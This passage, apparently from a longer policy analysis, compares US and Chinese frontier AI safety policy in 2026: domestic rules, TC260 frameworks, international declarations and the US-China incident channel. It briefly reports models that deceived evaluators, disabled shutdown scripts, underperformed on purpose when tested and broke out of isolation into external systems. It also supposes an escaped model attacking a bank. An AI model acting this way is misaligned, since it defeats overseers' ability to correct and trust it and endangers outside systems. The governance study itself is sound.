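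Trump pulled an order because he feared it would slow American companies, then signed it once the review period had shrunk by two-thirds. That is close to a textbook case of keeping a safety aim only when it places little burden on companies. The reported limits on Fable 5 are evidence against this reading, as is the August system's restriction on employees, which would inconvenience any company that volunteers. However, the Fable 5 case concerned foreign access, and a company can avoid the August restrictions by not taking part.

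On this evidence, "self-policing", Trump's own term for the accord, is the more accurate description of federal policy on frontier developers at the end of 2026. The renewed concern about cyber attacks still looks real. Officials spent months building a review system that their own party's deregulators disliked, and they had little to gain from doing so for show, especially as they kept the result secret. The government seems to want to know what the models can do, but it hasn't yet decided to stop anyone from releasing one. Its intentions will be clearer the first time a review finds a serious problem in an American model that its developer still wants to launch.

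## China's domestic rules measured against its safety statements

China has required AI models to be examined before release since 2023, while the White House spent much of 2026 putting together a voluntary system. But China's tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, and its leaders have made promises about much larger dangers.

Much of what English-language readers know about the follow-up to those promises comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and publishes reports on the field in China. Concordia belongs to the new AI safety working group of TC260, the standards committee behind China's frontier-risk frameworks. Its membership gives it a close view of how officials write these documents, and perhaps also a reason to judge them favourably.

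### What China has promised

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China proposed that countries test AI systems according to their risk and manage the riskier ones more strictly. China also asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and governments to keep the technology away from terrorists and organised criminals.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the proposals on testing and tiered management, and added proposals on emergency response and sharing information about threats. Premier Li Qiang argued at that month's Shanghai AI conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

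Both documents address the whole world and mostly say what "we should" do, so they look more like wishes than promises. But Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest TC260 framework, presents the two earlier frameworks as a way of carrying out the 2023 Initiative. If Chinese officials treat the Initiative as something to implement at home, it is fair to check how much of it they have implemented.

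Xi was more specific in his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. He called for new AI laws and regulations, technical systems for monitoring risks, and emergency response mechanisms, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the speech. Another contributor, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, noted that he explicitly mentioned "loss of control". She did not know of him mentioning that risk before for AI in particular. She was not sure he meant the term as Western researchers do, because an essay in the Party's main theory journal a day earlier had used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgment and power.

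These statements contain four promises that an outsider can check:

- test AI systems according to their risk
- regulate the riskier ones more strictly
- monitor risks and prepare for emergencies
- pass new laws on AI.

"Human control" is an aim rather than a measure, but a government that took it seriously would presumably want to know whether its companies' models can evade it.

### The rules companies have to follow

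| Binding rules | What someone has to check | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration (2022) | How a recommendation algorithm works and whether it is safe | The company |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | A model's answers, its training data and its keyword filters | The company |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | The company, then online platforms |
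| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Research projects, before they proceed | The institution's ethics committee or a service centre |
| Companion chatbot measures (July 2026) | Protection of minors and of users in crisis | The company |

The 2022 registration rules apply to recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company must register such an algorithm with the internet regulator, the CAC, within ten working days of launching its service. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a small sum for a large technology company.

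The 2023 measures on generative AI have more force because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can order a company to suspend its service. They require a safety assessment for any service offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, developers test their models for the 31 risks in the national standard, such as subversion and discrimination, and officials review the results before the service launches.

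Chinese regulators decide which AI services to examine based on how they might influence the public. Biden's order selected models by computing power, and Trump's selects them by cyber capabilities. A Chinese model that could design a pathogen might well go through the CAC's system, but only because it can also generate political content. The 2023 measures also exempt developers who offer no service to the public in China, so a laboratory can use a dangerous model internally without registering it.

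China's system of domestic AI rules seems to work by its own standards. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Party's control of information has become part of Chinese AI models and spreads as people in other countries adopt them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the first national standards on generative AI security, which support the system, focus on current harms and omit emerging frontier risks.

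China's labelling measures, which began with the first deepfake rules and later included a national campaign, help people recognise synthetic content, but they set no requirements for a model's capabilities.

The newest rules cover companion chatbots, services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in China*). The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), several provisions on children are stricter in the final text than in the draft. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14.

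The regulators also relaxed a safety requirement. Under the draft, a human had to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final text requires only that the company take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia says the regulators made the change because companies would have found the original requirement hard to meet at scale.

The ethics review measures come closest to addressing frontier risk because they apply while a model is still under development. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies now have to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts.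 An institution can pay an outside centre to do the reviews, but the same centre can't do both reviews of one project.

A committee of this kind could in principle stop a company from training a model that helps with biological weapons. However, it belongs to the company whose project it reviews, much like the board committees in Trump's September accord. How strict the reviews are will depend mostly on the standards for assessing ethical risk, which two state-backed institutes were still planning when the measures came out.

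For penalties, both of the 2026 measures lean mainly on existing laws, as the labelling measures do.

China has so far issued more warnings than rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and none of the measures described here is binding. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly in China early in 2026. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed in March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, then published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them within one or two years. Most of the threats are practical, such as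 leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but TC260 also suggests limits on autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system.

### Frontier risk on paper

TC260 has treated frontier risk seriously for longer than these rules suggest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found substantial material on frontier risk in version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2024). Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi went to the White House.

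TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown script, and of others that did worse on purpose after noticing that they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real external systems to improve their test scores, a description that closely resembles the incidents American companies disclosed that summer. The preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop beyond what people can foresee and control.

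An American safety researcher would recognise nearly all of this, but might be surprised that TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, on the grounds that "certain countries" use them to cut off the supply of chips. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment and make mistakes.

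The framework is only a committee's advice, though TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes it to English-language readers as something "the Chinese government issued", which makes its status easy to overestimate. The other Chinese measures that touch on frontier risk are also only advisory, or their binding requirements cover something else.

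| Measure | Legal force | Does it make tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 (September 2024, 2025 and 2026) | Guidance | No |
| TC260 guideline on emergency response (September 2025) | Recommended practice | No |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | Statute, but without new duties for developers | No |
| State Council's call for tiered rules and testing (29 June 2026) | Direction to ministries | Only if a ministry writes a rule |
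| CAC's warning about loss of control and biological risk (September 2026) | Warning | No |
| Scholars' draft AI laws (2024 to 2026) | None | Only if the legislature adopts such a duty |
| AI export controls (October 2026) | Binding on exporters | No, they concern access from abroad |

The emergency guideline partly fulfills the promise about emergencies. It sets out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guideline does not explicitly address frontier risks. Concordia interprets the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law mainly as a signal that AI is important.

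The State Council's call repeats what Xi's Initiative proposed more than two and a half years earlier. It carries more weight inside China than the Initiative did, because ministries answer to the State Council, while the foreign ministry handles diplomatic proposals. The call will not affect developers until a ministry acts on it.

The CAC's early September warning about loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, described in a brief by Concordia AI, may matter more than its legal force suggests. Unlike TC260, the CAC runs a system that services must pass before public release. By getting the standard behind that system revised, it could probably get companies to test whether their models help users with pathogens without waiting for a new law, an option the White House doesn't have.

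The absence of mandatory frontier tests is more telling in China than in the United States. The US government would need Congress to act before it could impose such tests on every developer, while the Chinese government already has the procedure, the regulator and the penalty but has chosen to use them for other purposes.

A national AI law could settle the matter, and the scholars drafting proposals for one have become more worried about extreme risks. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophes from a technical loss of control. Another group at the China University of Political Science and Law wants rules on emergency response and on accountability for extreme risks. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave most details to later regulations.

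Officials have sent mixed signals about whether they want a comprehensive AI law. Two articles in state media that April argued against one, in one case because conditions were "not ripe". Then on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up a basic and comprehensive AI law, along with safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) added that China still had no national law specifically on AI. Wang's promise went further than the justice minister's in March, which was only to speed up research into such legislation, but the report gives no date for a draft.

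The export controls are binding, and they are the hardest of these measures to interpret. Concordia says in its brief that they do not mean the end of open-weight models. In July, when the press was still reporting on possible restrictions, Arcesati couldn't tell whether the motive was concern about misaligned models or about technology leaking abroad. The reported American limits on Fable 5 raise the same question. China's controls also came only a month or so after TC260 had listed other countries' export controls as a safety risk.

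### Who would do the testing

Foreigners looking for a Chinese equivalent of CAISI usually find CnAISDA. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI summit in France in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but notes that it faces substantial challenges at home.

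Almost two years after its launch, CnAISDA is still a network that does no testing itself. It is useful because it lets Chinese experts meet foreign ones under a common name, but it has no power over companies. Its staff numbers and budget are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has grown since 2025. CAISI's $10 million budget is small, but it is public and can be debated.

CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, has the more serious testing capacity. In February 2026 it added frontier risks to its AI Safety Benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and its testing plans for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new risks. CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models, so buyers and foreign governments can't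 use them to find out which models are dangerous.

In July the authorities started building another safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns behind it, which are again ordinary product faults.

TC260's working group on AI safety, founded in March 2026, has members who could write a standard for frontier AI. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Lab, and at the first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks. His deputies come from CAICT, the emergency response team, a police research institute and a security evaluation centre. But TC260's six priorities for 2026 do not explicitly include tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest priorities are agent safety and "guardrails", and a standard on either could leave out biological weapons.

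According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks.

Research is growing faster than official testing. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, against about 36 in June 2025, though two single months are weak evidence of a trend. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody knows how much money reaches independent researchers. Concordia, a private organisation, also publishes the kind of risk monitoring that Xi called for. It runs a platform that rates the risks of frontier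 models, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

China has more of the resources needed to test frontier models than its lack of rules for them would suggest. It has capable laboratories, a state tester with a suitable benchmark and a committee that could write the standard, but no one has yet given any of them the job of testing every frontier model.

### Enforcement and cost

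The CAC enforces its content rules. Services must pass registration, and the national campaign that began in April 2026 targeted missing labels. China has no frontier-risk rules to enforce, and neither does the US federal government.

Public disclosure gives some idea of what companies do voluntarily. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results published by the time they launched (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

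This figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It counts every release since 2021, presumably including many older, weaker models that posed no frontier risk. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, which the CAC's system encourages because results go to officials rather than the public. But if the Chinese government wanted frontier test results made public, it could require companies to publish them, as California does with safety frameworks, so the low number is evidence about the rules as well as the companies.

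How much China has been willing to give up for AI safety depends heavily on the kind of safety. Beijing accepts real sacrifices for political control. Registration delays launches, and companies spend money on thousands of test questions and on keyword lists that make their products less useful. Beijing has kept these requirements, so speed is not its only concern.

Beijing has been less willing to burden companies for other reasons. The softer rule on suicidal users is a small example, and it resembles Trump's decision to shorten the review period in his June order. Open-weight models are a more important example. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. Yet Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source in July. Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make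 other countries depend on its technology.

There are decent safety arguments for open models, since outside researchers can examine them, so China's support for them doesn't prove that it is indifferent to safety. But China could support open models and still require that the most capable ones be tested before release. It has not imposed this requirement, which would delay releases somewhat and perhaps occasionally lead a developer to cancel one.

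The foreign ministry also quickly rejected the most demanding safety measure proposed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development. On 14 September, the same day version 3.0 of the framework came out, the ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei had also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*), and Beijing would probably have objected to that whatever it thought of a slowdown.

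### Aimed abroad, or built in stages?

One explanation for this record is that Chinese leaders talk about frontier safety mainly to impress foreigners. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes the Shanghai conference as a "shopfront" where China presents its products and governance ideas to the world. CnAISDA launched in France. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, thinks China's leaders now have more reason to show that they share international concerns, because credible global leadership requires it and it could help Chinese models in foreign markets. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

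Evidence from inside China makes it harder to explain the safety statements as an effort to impress foreigners. TC260 publishes its frameworks during a domestic cybersecurity week. According to Lu, Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. In January, Xi had already warned about loss of control, though of future technologies in general, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Foreigners see only summaries of those sessions, so they are poorly suited to impressing a foreign audience.

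The other explanation is that regulators are building towards frontier rules in stages, as they did with labelling. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described this approach when version 2.0 appeared, noting that the CAC had not hurried to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI and had kept up its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The events of 2026 fit this explanation quite well. Within ten months, TC260 founded its working group, CAICT widened its benchmark, the State Council asked for testing, the CAC issued its warning and the planning agency promised a law. Schaefer expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of capabilities before release. In December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow. Concordia's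 briefs mention Chinese companies that have released a model in stages or limited its cyber abilities.

The comparison with labelling has a weakness, however. The labelling rules were binding from the first version, whereas TC260 has published three editions of a framework on frontier risk in two years and no regulator has taken the first binding step. The companion chatbot rules went from draft to law in about seven months, which shows that Beijing can move fast when it has decided what it wants.

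The Chinese government may not have decided what to do about AI safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from before the May 2026 summit, thought that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Lu gives a plausible reason for the delay. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers thought that the safety of the underlying models was a distant concern and that rules on applications were enough. Indecision would explain why the frameworks contain serious analysis but don't require anyone to act on it.

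The staged explanation seems more likely than the foreign-audience one, mainly because so much of the work is done by domestic bodies that few foreigners follow. The evidence for it is still more about preparation than results. The next revision of the national standard for generative AI would be a good test, because the drafters once included chemical and biological weapons in the standard and then removed them. If they restore them and the CAC starts refusing registration to models that fail, that would be far better evidence than a version 4.0 of the framework.

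## International commitments and the US-China talks

Either government can weaken or drop its domestic AI rules on its own, but if it ignores an international agreement it has signed, other governments can cite the text against it. The agreements that the United States and China have joined are therefore useful evidence about both governments, as long as those agreements include commitments to act.

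### Who signed what

Most international texts on AI ask governments for very little.

| Text | United States | China | Duties for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | None beyond further talks |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it | None, only recommendations |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Joined the consensus | Proposed it | None, only recommendations |
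| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | None |
| Military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | None, only principles |
| UN scientific panel on AI, vote on its members, February 2026 | Against | In favour | None, the panel writes reports |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | None, only voluntary initiatives |
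| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines |

At Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States and China acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but they left developers mostly responsible for testing and agreed mainly to continue discussions. The two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations and do not cover military AI.

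China co-sponsored the American resolution but continued to test chatbots for political content. The resolution's strongest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with international human rights law. Supporting it carried little risk for Beijing, because nobody can enforce the passage and China maintains that it respects human rights.

The US and Chinese signing records diverged in 2025, when China signed the Paris summit statement and the US refused. Vance's speech at the summit suggests that the Americans were resisting regulation. Britain also refused, but it complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. A government can therefore also refuse to sign because it wants a stronger text.

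The UN panel consists of 40 scientists who report on AI every year. It can only write reports, not prescribe policy, but the US still voted against its members in the General Assembly. Only Paraguay joined the US, while 117 countries voted in favour. China's vote in favour committed it to very little, since the panel has no right to enter Chinese laboratories.

Later that month, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. The US then signed the summit's declaration along with China and dozens of other countries, which didn't really contradict Kratsios because the declaration doesn't establish any global governance.

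The summits on military AI are more revealing because their texts became more detailed over time. The US and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul a year later, the US endorsed a more specific blueprint and China did not. By the A Coruña summit, the US government had changed, and neither country was among the 35 of the 85 present that signed a list of principles.

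Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the US government did not. Later that month, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

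China has signed more of these texts than the US since 2025. But none of them would have required China to change anything at home, so its signatures are little evidence of whether it accepts limits on itself. The talks between the two governments are better evidence, because each side wants something specific from the other.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, supported by the CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the planning agency. Geopolitechs thinks the Americans treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk,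 while China saw them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had done.

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office.

The most specific result of the US-China talks came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, so either can quote it against the other. The US had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, so the Lima understanding was, at least on paper, a bigger change for China than for the US.

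Even so, the two governments gave up fairly little by agreeing to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war, and neither let the other verify compliance. The understanding also covers only the final decision. A leader with ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack might rely almost entirely on an AI system's judgement that missiles were coming, and this would still count as human control. But the understanding does name an act that both sides agreed not to automate, which no text in the table does.

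In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the announcement gave no time frame and that the US had issued no similar statement. Trump's remarks on the flight home suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards.

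### September 2026 in New York and Washington

The dialogue began on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, where Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) described the meeting mainly as preparation for the leaders' summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, although the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

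Security officials and diplomats handled AI at the 2024 Geneva talks, but the people who negotiate tariffs now handle it. This helps because Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, and He, as a vice premier, has more authority over Chinese ministries than the foreign ministry does. It also makes AI safety easier to trade away, and a government that is angry about tariffs can cancel the AI talks along with the rest of the meeting.

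Two days after the New York meeting, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Late the next night, his staff published a list of summit results that included new arrangements on AI.

Roytburg sees this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match. That is right, but the contradiction is narrow. Bessent's proposal conflicts with Trump's wish to leave everything where it was, because a new notification system would be a change. The proposal is consistent with refusing to let the UN regulate AI, since a president can do that and still want a direct line to the only other government whose companies build comparable models. The US and the Soviet Union made many agreements of that sort.

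Xi's language that week was much more consistent with the talks. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the White House meeting, he told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should continue the dialogue on risks and benefits. He also repeated that people must keep control of AI.

By then, almost anyone could use the phrase "human control". Roytburg points out that Xi's words closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. One of those speakers, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chaired the UN panel, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The word "demonstrably" matters because a government that accepted it would have to let someone outside the laboratory see the evidence, which Xi's wording does not require.

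At the same Security Council meeting, Amodei proposed that governments first make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China went straight to the alert system, without the ban or the verification.

### The incident channel

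Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

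China confirmed both points the next morning in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Bessent later said that if one country's models caused a serious incident, its government should be able to alert the other quickly. But on 17 November, two months after the New York talks, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'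 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The harder problem is that a government can only share information it has. Suppose an American model under test escapes its isolated environment and breaks into a Chinese bank's systems, much as OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The US government would have to hear about it from the company before it could warn China. No federal law on frontier models requires the company to report it. California's law does, but it gives the company 15 days and the report goes to the state. China's guideline on AI incidents is only recommended. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules that neither government has fully written.

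A government would also have reason not to send a warning, because sending one would reveal to a rival that the government's best model can escape its developers, and roughly how. The government might also be admitting responsibility for the damage. A rival that suspected a deliberate attack might not believe the warning anyway.

A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two armed forces already had ways to reach each other.

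These limits justify modest expectations, but the channel could still be useful. The hotline set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963 didn't oblige either side to call, yet their leaders used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. A line that both sides test regularly could serve a similar purpose for AI, even without strict rules about its use. Evidence of such tests, or a named office at each end, would be a better sign of commitment than another statement from the leaders.

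### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the US expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been real progress, since both governments' domestic policies are weakest on pre-release testing.

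The leaders met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is unclear whether a separate round of the dialogue took place. Yonhap had guessed in September that the promised "exchange" would be the leaders' meeting itself. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions no session of AI officials, no exchange of testing methods and no working incident channel. Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence of it, in which he called for closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. In the same account, Trump listed "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, after farm products and energy.

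If the summit conversation was the November round, the governments technically held the talks on schedule but produced little. If they planned a separate session, neither side's account of the summit mentions it. Officials may have met without announcing it, and they could plausibly want to keep talks about model testing private, but an unannounced meeting can't reassure anyone who wasn't there.

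At the wider APEC meeting on the same day, Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The strongest claims about Shenzhen came from the American side after the delegation returned home. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

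The first version would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself. The second would allow this if a human had ordered the operation, and would rule out almost nothing that either army does now. A written text would settle which version the presidents meant, but a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

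Trump made a broader claim on the day of Bessent's interview. He told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. Sputnik gives his words only in Chinese translation, so his exact wording is uncertain.

The bilateral record looks quite different when each result has to appear in both governments' accounts:

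| Claimed result | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| A government dialogue on AI (May 2026) | Not at first, confirmed in September | Yes |
| An incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Human involvement in major military operations (November 2026) | Yes, from Bessent | Not in the official account |
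| Joint AI safety rules (November 2026) | Yes, from Trump as reported by Sputnik | Not in the official account |

China has not publicly acknowledged the last two claims, so neither belongs on the list of limits it has accepted, and neither can be used to show that Beijing broke a promise. China's silence doesn't prove that Trump and Bessent invented them, because Chinese summit accounts are selective and the country's armed forces may have objected to publishing anything about military AI.

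In September, the White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua's announcement the next morning used "artificial intelligence", and its November account used "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump had said. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about accounts from only one side, because if the White House overstated the agreement on terminology, it could also have overstated any agreement on weapons.

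### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries. Roytburg notes that none of them is a major Western democracy. China presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

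Many governments have good reasons to want this. A country with no large AI companies may worry more about losing access to the technology than about losing control of it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones.

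Pakistan's argument could apply equally to a Chinese safety rule. If China required its companies to hold back a dangerous open-weight model, the organisation's members would be among the first to lose access. Because the organisation exists to spread AI, it has a reason to resist the kind of limit that frontier safety might require.

China's proposal for the organisation covered governance as well as innovation and development. But the public case for joining has been mostly about access, and nothing in Roytburg's account of the launch suggests that members must test models, report incidents or delay releases. On that evidence, it is mainly a development organisation. China is probably the only member with companies near the frontier, so a serious safety duty in the charter would fall almost entirely on China. Accepting such a duty would therefore be unusually good evidence that China is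 sincere about safety. The charter appears not to include one, so Beijing has missed an opportunity to show its sincerity.

### The gap on each side

The American gap is mostly between what Trump says in public and the more cautious position his officials negotiate in private. It narrowed during the autumn, after the White House published the incident channel and Bessent defended it in a speech. The Trump administration says it doesn't want global governance of AI and votes accordingly, even when the proposal is only for a panel of scientists.

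China endorses AI governance in general but has publicly accepted few specific limits on itself. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and China has signed or voted for most of what the UN and the AI summits have produced. The limits it has publicly accepted are human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a channel whose terms nobody has published. It has not agreed to let foreigners test a Chinese frontier model or verify how one is used, and it has not joined the more detailed texts on military AI.

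The United States has accepted the same two limits and has offered China no right of inspection either, so the two governments have committed to about equally little in their dealings with each other. China is easier to accuse of hypocrisy because it asks for international rules and the Trump administration doesn't, but American models are no safer for the rest of the world as a result.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which is their next chance to add to these commitments. If both sides published a written version of the military understanding, it would be their first new joint limit on military AI since Lima.

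## Whether competition explains both gaps

The United States and China both say that AI has to be safe, but neither requires companies to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The usual explanation is that they are competing, so each government drops or weakens a safety measure when it expects the measure to make it fall behind the other in model quality, foreign customers or military strength.

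### What the claim predicts

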